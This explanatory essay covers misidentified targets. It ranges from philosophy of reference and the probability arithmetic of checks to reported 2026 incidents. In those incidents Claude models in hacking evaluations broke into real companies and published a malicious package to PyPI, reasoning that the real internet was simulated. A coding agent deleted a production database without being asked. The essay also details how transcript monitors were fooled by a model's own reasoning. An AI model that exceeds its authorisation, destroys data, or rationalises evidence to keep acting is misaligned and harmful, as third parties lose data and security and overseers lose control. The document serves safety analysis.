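# Acting on the wrong target: how AI systems and people mistake one thing for another, and which checks catch it

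## What it means to act on the wrong target, and how much a check can show

A person or machine acts on the wrong target when it does the intended thing correctly, but to something other than what the instruction was about. Suppose a woman wants to email a contract to her colleague Anna. She attaches the right file and types "Anna", and the email program fills in the address of a customer with the same name. She looks at the address line, sees "Anna", and presses send. Pilots, police officers and hospital doctors make the same kind of error with worse results. So do AI agents, which are AI models that operate software or machinery by issuing commands. For example, a coding agent may delete a live database that it mistakes for a test copy.

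Other errors can look similar from the outside. If the woman had deleted Anna's last message when she meant to answer it, she would have taken the wrong action on the right target. If she had picked the right address but the message had bounced because the file was too large, she would have chosen the right action and target, but the action would have failed. And if the contract had reached her colleague, but company rules barred him or her from seeing it, she would have had the right target but lacked permission to share the contract.

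Authorisation, or permission to act on a target, is the easiest of these to confuse with identifying the target, because the two often go wrong together. Someone with permission to act on the intended target usually has none for the thing they act on by mistake. But an administrator may have permission to delete both the live database and the test copy, and then permission checks won't stop them from deleting the wrong one.

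### From cue to action

The intended target is the particular thing an instruction is about. Whoever carries out the instruction starts with a cue, which is anything that helps to find the target, such as a name, an address, a number, a description or a picture. Resolution is the step from the cue to one particular thing. A check, if there is one, is an observation made after resolution and meant to confirm that the thing found is the intended one. The actual target is the thing the action then reaches. In the email example, the cue was a first name, the email program resolved it, and the check was a glance at the address line. Reading out the full address would have helped, but the glance could not, because the line would have read "Anna" whether or not the program had found the right person.

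AI systems resolve cues in several ways, and each fails in its own way. The simplest is a lookup. To open a website, an agent sends the site's name to the internet's directory service and gets back a numerical address. File paths, customer numbers and patient numbers work similarly. A lookup returns whatever is stored under that exact cue, or an error if nothing is. It doesn't show whether the cue was the right one to use, and if someone has since pointed the name at a different machine, the same cue leads to that machine instead.

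A search ranks candidates by how well they match a query, and an agent will often take the top one. Some candidate ranks first even when the right item is not in the collection. Image comparison has the same weakness. A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, so that photographs of one person tend to get similar lists, and then measures how far apart two lists are. If the wanted person is not on file, the closest face belongs to someone else. A threshold can reject candidates that are too far away, but somebody has to choose it, and a stranger who looks very like the wanted person will still be accepted.

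Agents that use a computer through its screen often work from a screenshot. Given the screenshot and an instruction such as "open the March invoice", the model predicts a pair of coordinates, and the mouse clicks whatever is there. Researchers use the term "grounding" for linking words to a position on a screen or an object in a scene. A model that has learned only to produce coordinates will produce them even when no March invoice is on the screen.

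That last case lacks abstention, which means declining to act, or asking, because no candidate fits or because several do. A lookup abstains automatically when the name is unknown, but developers have to build abstention into the other methods, for instance with a threshold or with training examples in which the correct answer is that the item is absent.

### What a name picks out and what its user means

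All of this assumes that there is one intended target. Philosophers of language have spent decades on cases where that is less clear than it seems. They call the thing that a name or description picks out its referent. The most useful case here comes from Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977).

Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other replies that he is raking the leaves. In their language "Jones" names Jones and never Smith, yet in some sense they have both just talked about Smith. Kripke calls Jones the semantic referent, which is what the name refers to by the conventions of the language. He calls Smith the speaker's referent, which he tentatively defined as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent, and here that belief is false.

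This hardly matters in a conversation about leaves, but it would if one of the two handed a helper a letter and said "Give this to Jones." The helper could follow the name and go to Jones's house, or follow the speaker's gaze and go to the man with the rake. If the letter is Jones's post, the name is the right guide. The speaker's gaze is the better guide in an example from *Kripke on Donnellan*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, where someone shouts "Smith, get out of the way of that car!" when the man in the road is Jones. The warning is meant for whoever is about to be hit. Whether to follow the name or the gaze therefore depends on the purpose of the instruction.

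The leaf-raking case may not have a clear answer. The philosopher Michael Devitt has suggested that the two speakers perhaps refer partly to Jones and partly to Smith, a view that Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, mentions without taking a side. Bianchi argues that Kripke did not need to distinguish two kinds of reference. If someone means to email one person and emails another, the intention has failed, and nobody says that the first person got an email in some special sense. This seems right for actions, since the contract went only to the customer. Devitt's suggestion is more troublesome for anyone who takes orders, because a speaker who has mixed up two people may have no settled view about which one he meant until somebody points out the mistake.

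Kripke was responding to a distinction that Donnellan (1966) drew in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*. A speaker who says "Bring me the book on the table" may have a particular book in mind. If the table is bare, a book lying beside it may well be the right one, so an assistant should look around. But the speaker may instead want whatever book somebody has left on a prized antique table. If that table is bare, nobody can obey the order, and the assistant should abstain. The wording is identical in both cases. The distinction reached AI research early. Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan’s Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, analysed the cognitive structures behind the two uses as a first step towards building a model of how referring works.

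An assistant, human or artificial, has no direct access to what the speaker has in mind, only to the words and the circumstances. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, defines the public referent as the object that best fits all the public evidence, at the time of speaking, about what the speaker is trying to talk about. In one of Smit's examples, somebody speaks of the richest man in the world. The speaker means Warren Buffett, wrongly believing him to be the richest. The richest man is in fact Carlos Slim, but any reasonable listener would assume that the speaker means Bill Gates. A sensible assistant with a message for the richest man in the world would therefore take it to Gates, even though he is neither the richest man nor the one the speaker meant. If the assistant doesn't ask whom the speaker means, the public referent is about the best target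 available.

Asking is often enough to identify the right target. Suppose two people both know two Borises, a private friend and a former Prime Minister. When one of them mentions Boris, the other would naturally ask, "Which Boris do you mean?" In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), the answer "the former Prime Minister" appears to settle the matter. This is a name collision, where two different things share one name. The address book with two Annas also had a name collision, but the email program filled in an address without asking which Anna was meant.

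But a question only helps if the person answering it knows the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts a case from David Kaplan. A man at his desk points over his shoulder, without turning round, at the place where his picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap normally hangs, and calls it a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Someone has replaced it with a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew. On Kaplan's original view, the man has said something false about the Agnew picture. If asked whether he means the picture behind him, he will confidently say yes. File paths and server addresses can go stale in the same way, when a different file or server now sits at the same path or address.

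People can also use a name correctly without being able to recognise its bearer. In Kripke's example, someone who has overheard the name "Richard Feynman", and knows only that Feynman is a physicist, can still ask who Feynman is and be asking about him. The name refers to Feynman through a chain of earlier speakers, whom the asker need not be able to identify. So a person or an agent can have the right name for a thing and still have no way to check whether the thing in front of them is the one it names.

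### How much a passed check is worth

A check that passes feels like confirmation. How much it in fact confirms depends on two rates: how often right items pass it, and how often wrong ones do. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells how far evidence should move a belief, combines them with the chance that the item was right before the check:

P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)]

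The upright bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the chance that the item is right given that it passed.

Suppose a system picks the right item 95% of the time, and a check then passes 99% of right items but also 80% of wrong look-alikes. In 10,000 cases, the system picks 9,500 right items, of which 9,405 pass, and 500 wrong ones, of which 400 pass. About 95.9% of the 9,805 items that pass are right, so passing the check raises the probability that an item is right by less than one percentage point. The 400 wrong items that pass now wrongly appear confirmed.

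A second check might pass right items just as often as the first but pass only 2% of look-alikes. Ten wrong items would then get through instead of 400, and the chance that a passed item is right would rise to about 99.9%. This is a discriminating check, meaning that the right target usually passes it and a similar wrong one usually fails. A team that tested the two checks only on right items would see no difference between them.

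| Check | Right items that pass | Look-alikes that pass | Chance that a passed item is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| One weak check | 99% | 80% | about 95.9% |
| Two independent weak checks | 98% pass both | 64% pass both | about 96.7% |
| The same weak check, repeated from the same source | 99% | 80% | about 95.9% |
| One discriminating check | 99% | 2% | about 99.9% |

Combining weak checks is a slow way to reach the same result. Two checks are independent if their results are unrelated among right items and also among wrong items. Two independent weak checks bring the figure to about 96.7%. It would take nineteen to match the single discriminating check, and about one right item in six would fail at least one of them.

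Second checks are often not independent of the first. A shared-source check draws on the same record as the first check, so it repeats any error in that record. For example, if a clerk confirms an address against a printout of the database it came from, any address that passed the first check will pass again, whether right or wrong, and the figure stays at 95.9%. Many real pairs of checks are only partly independent. They use separate procedures but share an assumption, so they provide less evidence than two fully independent checks.

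The rate at which look-alikes pass a check has to be measured on the wrong items that actually turn up. Checking that a building is large and has a walled yard rules out very little if the likely confusion is between a barracks and a school, even though it would rule out most buildings in a city. Resolution makes this worse because the wrong candidates that survive it all match the cue, so any check that reuses the cue will pass them.

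Even a weak check gives good reason to stop when it fails. In the example, 95 right items and 100 wrong ones fail the weak check, so a failure lowers the chance that the item is right from 95% to about 49%. A check matters more when resolution has left real doubt. With two equally likely Annas, a pass on the weak check raises the chance of having the right one from 50% to about 55%, and a pass on the discriminating check raises it to about 98%.

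These rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. People seldom know the real rates, and the rate for look-alikes is harder to measure because testing it requires a set of items known to be wrong.

### When the person checking already has an answer

So far we have treated a check's pass rate as fixed, as if a machine did the checking, but people who check something usually have a view already. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. A closely related tendency is to look for evidence that supports the belief.

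In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason ran the best-known experiment on how people test their guesses. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, which fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong rule. Sets like 8, 10, 12 fit both the students' guess and the true rule, so no number of them could show which was right. A set such as 1, 2, 3 could have, because it fits only the true rule. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that trying cases one expects to fit is often a sound strategy, and that it fails here because the true rule is much wider than the guess.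 This is a fair defence of the students, but it is less reassuring for anyone identifying a target, where the usual problem is that the description fits more things than the person using it supposes.

An observer's bias can undermine an otherwise good check. If an observer who expects the right item explains away so many mismatches that 40% of look-alikes pass the discriminating check instead of 2%, the chance that a passed item is right falls from 99.9% to about 97.9%. In 10,000 cases, 200 wrong items would pass instead of 10.

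Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong output even when the available evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Organisations often add a human reviewer to an automated match as a second, independent check, but its independence depends a good deal on when the reviewer sees the machine's score. A reviewer who compares two photographs before seeing the score can disagree with it for reasons of her own. If she sees the score first and uses it to resolve doubtful features, her approval partly repeats the machine's result and has to count as a shared-source check.

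## Claude models that attacked real companies during security tests, 2026

Before Anthropic releases a new Claude AI model, it tests how well the model can break into computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers invent a company, hide secret text (the "flag") on one of its simulated machines, and instruct the model to retrieve it. Since the company doesn't exist, an attack on the intended target harms nobody.

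In seven test runs, four Claude models attacked real organisations instead of the simulated targets. The security firm Irregular had built all the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

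Anthropic found the first cases in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

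### A fictional company with a real namesake

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the simulated machine, as intended, without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a web application on the public internet. It broke into the application, copied user data, deleted a user's account, and stopped only when the system no longer responded. Claude mistook the same business for the target in three other runs of the exercise.

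This was a name collision. Opus 4.7 searched for the target company's name and found the one match on the open internet, which was a real company's site. In its written reasoning, the model gave two grounds for treating the site as part of the exercise: the site had the target's name, and the model could reach it from the exercise network. Neither ground could distinguish the right target from the wrong one. The model had searched by name, so any site it found that way would have had the right name. Reachability would have been a good check on a sealed network, which Anthropic had told the model it was on, but the network was connected to the open internet, so the model could reach almost any public website.

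The target's internal network addresses were a better cue than its name, and according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the instructions gave both. The real company's website was outside that network, so comparing addresses would have exposed the mistake. But the model had already spent hours trying the simulated machine without success, and nothing in the prompt told it to stay there.

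Inside the real system, Opus 4.7 also found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" ("ctf" usually stands for capture-the-flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them behind. An account like this looks like independent confirmation to a model that is unsure whether a system belongs to an exercise. If Anthropic is right, relying on the accounts would be a shared-source check, because earlier runs had created them by making the same mistake.

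Anthropic later cut the transcript at various points and inserted questions. Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the business was a real operating company, and was unsure the rest of the time. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the system. Both answers could be true if a real company had agreed to take part in the exercise, which was the explanation the model gave the most weight. Companies do sometimes invite outsiders to attack their systems, but the model had no evidence that this one had.

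When Anthropic re-ran key moments, the model considered ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Yet when the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The second question strongly suggests the right answer, and Anthropic warns that the phrasing of its questions affected the replies. Even so, the model needed no new facts to reach the correct conclusion, only to check where its permission came from.

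### Why proof that the company was real changed nothing

Anthropic replayed parts of the attack to find out what caused it. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence Opus 4.7 saw, and had it continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the computers' responses. An AI grader then recorded whether Opus 4.7 acted against the real company.

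| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or user data | Altered data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Domain record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages would fit 48 replays of each version, in which case a single replay separates 69% from 67%.

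The domain record had no visible effect because the model already thought the target was probably a real company. Anthropic had also asked Opus 4.7 to divide its probability among three explanations. On average it gave 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The attack was permissible under the first two. A record of a years-old business counts against the first explanation but fits the other two equally well. Even ruling out the first completely would only have lowered the chance that the attack was allowed from 74% to about 65% (47 parts out of the remaining 72). A model's stated probabilities may not drive its actions, but here they fit what it did.

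A notice that forbids access distinguishes between the last two explanations, since a company that had agreed to the attack would be unlikely to post one. The banner cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases were reading. The operator's note probably worked better because it came from the person giving the instructions, whereas a banner on the target's own system could be part of the exercise.

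Asking who had granted permission would have caught the mistaken identity, because Opus 4.7 had permission to attack the simulated company but not the real company with the same name.

Each replay starts from a transcript that already contains hours of the model's own choices, so the rates describe a model in the middle of a long attack. They don't show how often it would attack the company if it came across the website at the start.

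### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated.

Mythos 5's exercise contained a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a certain Python package (a bundle of reusable code) from PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. No package of that name existed there. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI so that the fictional company would install it, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic thinks that all of them belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

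Early on, the model noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet. It then wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but in the same piece of reasoning it concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic reports two of its reasons: it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, and the computers' clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct, though a model trained on older text may find that date surprising. When the security firms' scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

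Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each computer output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled an output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it had described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it had not addressed whether the output was real.

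This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about every output, whereas the original model was free to say nothing. Anthropic had also told the original that there was no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect simulated outputs. But the model should have become less sure that it was in a simulation as it saw more evidence against that, and its answers instead became more confident. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

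Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those that the researchers described as private notes. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, since it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. Overall, when the researchers asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, the model withdrew its admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

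Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the tools produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. These tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

In replays, researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs. It abandoned its original route only after a line explicitly identified the server as a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

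A reminder of the task's limits worked better, as long as it was recent. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message came last in the transcript, 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely. This suggests that a single statement of scope at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more may lose much of its effect.

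### A model that tested whether the internet was real

The research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, had a target that was set to shut down automatically after 24 hours. When the target shut down, the model went looking for it and reached the open internet. It then reasoned and ran checks at length to determine whether this internet was real.

Some of the model's tests were good. It compared a certificate authority's digital fingerprint with the publicly known value and found an exact match, which would be hard to fake. But it also gave weight to weaker signs, such as a reply that seemed too quick to have crossed a real network, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% of it pointed to a real internet, while the model had judged only 31% that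 way during the run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The model had accepted that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. That belief is hard to test, because a perfect replica would pass every check that the real internet passes. The model therefore took new evidence of realism as a sign of how good the replica was. It then scanned machines near its old target, mistook them for the targets of other competitors, and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. Much later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

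In July, Anthropic had pointed to this decision as an encouraging sign, but the replays suggest it was lucky. In replays starting when the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance was 5.5% for every ten actions, independent of what came before, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if it tends to repeat its earlier choices, as the momentum effect suggests, it might have continued far longer. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one lowered the ten-action rate to zero, while starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%.

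Allowing the model to end a broken exercise without penalty made a large difference. After Anthropic added this to the instructions, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it attacked a third party's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise.

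### Three explanations of the same runs

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It had told the models that they had no internet access but left them connected, so it was arguably reasonable for them to think that what they found was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also said that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

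The evidence supports the change more clearly for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.7. When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, what it wrote changed but its actions stayed much the same, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Opus 4.7 was careless about permission, but it mostly held back once it saw evidence that it had none. A clear statement of scope might well have prevented its attack. The operational failure still matters, since Anthropic maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

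Irregular puts more weight on the environment. It says it normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but the check missed this domain, which was little known. Different models from several of its customers then made the same mistake, and in one case a model went to another site with a somewhat similar name. Irregular doesn't name the other customers, but it says all the later public disclosures concern the same underlying issue. It sees nothing particularly notable in any specific model's behaviour.

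Models from several companies fell into the same trap, which is good evidence that the trap mattered but doesn't show that the models were equally likely to fall into it. Anthropic placed nine Claude models at the point where Opus 4.7 had discovered the real company and sampled each model's next step. The newer Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 82% of the time, and Opus 4.7 about 17%.

The two companies also count differently. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and reports "a handful of cases", fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic counted six runs in July and seven in September, and said that each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. Irregular may be grouping the incidents by cause. Its rate is consistent with Anthropic's figures, since six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But most runs never reach a point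 where the model could attack a real company. Once Opus 4.7 had found the real company, it acted against it in more than two-thirds of replays.

Anthropic blames the internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. Irregular agrees that the access was unintentional but says controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may miss what a model could do for them. If so, testers can't rely only on sealing the network for protection.

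Independent findings would help to settle these differences. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's other work on Anthropic that autumn covered different subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August. In November, METR published a longer study of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. The replay figures come from Anthropic's study of its own models, in which AI graders did much of the scoring. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least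 check its reading of that run.

### Which monitors would have caught the runs

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Monitors are programs that read an AI agent's activity and flag or block what looks harmful.

The filters in Anthropic's released products would have stopped every run almost immediately. The instructions alone were enough to trigger them, because they described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic ran the filters on only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, many of them before the model had reached the internet. The filters are a useful safeguard for ordinary users, but they can't check whether the model has the right target, because an attack on the simulated company triggers them just as an attack on a real one does. Anthropic turns them off for these tests for the same reason.

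A second monitor, from the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before it happens. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's activity looked much like a normal exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

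The third monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor was meant to provide a second opinion, but with the reasoning included it became a shared-source check, relying on the model's own account of the situation.

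Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always work, though. In the research model's transcript, the same monitor flagged nothing in the commands or their results. It caught the incident only because the model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either run raised an alarm, would have caught all three incidents, but with more false alarms.

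Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and ends the run. It reports that this monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. The monitor's performance on new kinds of escape is less certain, because Anthropic built it after finding the incidents.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise, modelled on the incidents, that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. It also notes that the newer models took harmful actions only after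 writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this exercise. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they wrongly concluded that a real system was simulated.

The newer models did not do better in every replay. At the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined to continue.

In November, Anthropic published a test called Siren, in which it gave six models routine maintenance tasks inside environments it had deliberately left insecure. The models could not finish some of the tasks without going outside their environment. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Mythos 5 misused what it found outside in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The four newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, although they looked or tried to look outside in 21% to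 32%. When the researchers described the environment and added six written rules, the models went outside 68% to 96% less often, but Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the newest models wrote that they might be in a test. The researchers don't know whether the models' caution comes from training or from this suspicion. If it comes from the suspicion, the effect is the opposite of the one in the summer's incidents. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) adds that the rates don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use.

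### Setting limits and choosing names

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Before every evaluation, testers should verify that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another. They should also list what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions rather than statements of fact. For example, they should write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left the connection open, instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, a model that trusts it has reason to conclude that the internet it reaches is fake.

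Irregular's remedy is to check its fictional names again before each run, because people constantly register new domains. This would catch a company that appeared after the test was written. But the original check failed because the real domain was obscure, and a repeated search could miss it again.

A safer method is to use names that nobody can register. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test", ".example" and ".invalid", along with the domain example.com and certain blocks of numerical addresses, for testing and documentation. A model that looks up such a name on the open internet can't land on a stranger's website, so nobody has to catch that mistake. However, an address ending in ".invalid" reveals that the company is fictional, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testers who need realistic names can register ordinary domains themselves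 and keep them registered for as long as the test is in use.

Reserved names prevent only an exact match between web addresses. Opus 4.7 looked for anything that belonged to the company, and a real business can still trade under a similar name. Reserved names also would not have protected the neighbours of the research model's target, which the model attacked because of their position on the network.

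In the Mythos 5 case, checking that the package name was unused would have falsely reassured the testers. Nobody owned the name in the fictional company's instructions, so it would have passed the check, but the model was able to claim it for the same reason. Where a public registry offers no reserved names, testers can publish a harmless placeholder under the name first, which would have prevented Mythos 5 from registering the package as its own.

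## Coding agents that deleted live data they took for test data

Reserved names keep a test away from strangers' systems, but a company also has to keep its tests away from its own live systems. Software companies usually run at least two copies of their product. Customers use the production copy, and developers test changes on a staging copy, which ideally holds only data that nobody would miss. Developers keep the copies similar because a test on a very different system would prove little, so anyone who mistakes one for the other will see much of what they expect to see.

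On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on the staging copy at PocketOS deleted the company's production database. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential, such as a password or key, was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk.

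To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove that it has permission. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier, which begins "3d2c42fb". Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

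The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the backups there too, so PocketOS had to fall back on a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent sent the command to delete the volume, and says the API treated it like any other authenticated request. Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours if someone had deleted the volume through its dashboard, but the agent used an older route that had no delay. His account of the backups is different. He says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another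 site.

Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, yet more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Once he reached its chief executive, Jake Cooper, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, according to both men's statements in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

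### Which volume the agent thought it was deleting

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the volume's identifier was "shared across environments". Railway calls each copy of a project, such as staging or production, an environment.

This leaves two possible mistakes. The agent may have used the identifier of a production volume, believing that it belonged to a separate staging volume. Or the identifier may have covered storage in both environments, and the agent expected to delete only the staging part. The second is possible because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume as it exists in one environment. The delete command applies to the volume and destroys "all its data". Neither Crane nor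 Abdelwahab explains where the agent found the identifier, so it could have made either mistake.

Deleting a staging volume would also have been outside the agent's task, so the agent chose the wrong action as well as the wrong target. But most of the damage came from choosing the wrong target, because PocketOS would probably have lost only test data if the agent had been right about staging.

### Why nothing in the exchange gave the mistake away

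An identifier like "3d2c42fb" is opaque, meaning its characters carry no information about what it identifies. Giving each volume its own identifier avoids name collisions, but a reader can't tell from the string whether the volume holds live bookings or invented ones. Checking that the identifier is correctly formed doesn't help, because it is in either case.

Railway's permission check didn't prevent the deletion either. Railway checked whether the token gave permission to delete the volume, and it did, because it was an account token, which gives access to everything in the user's account. The same check would have passed for any other volume PocketOS had there.

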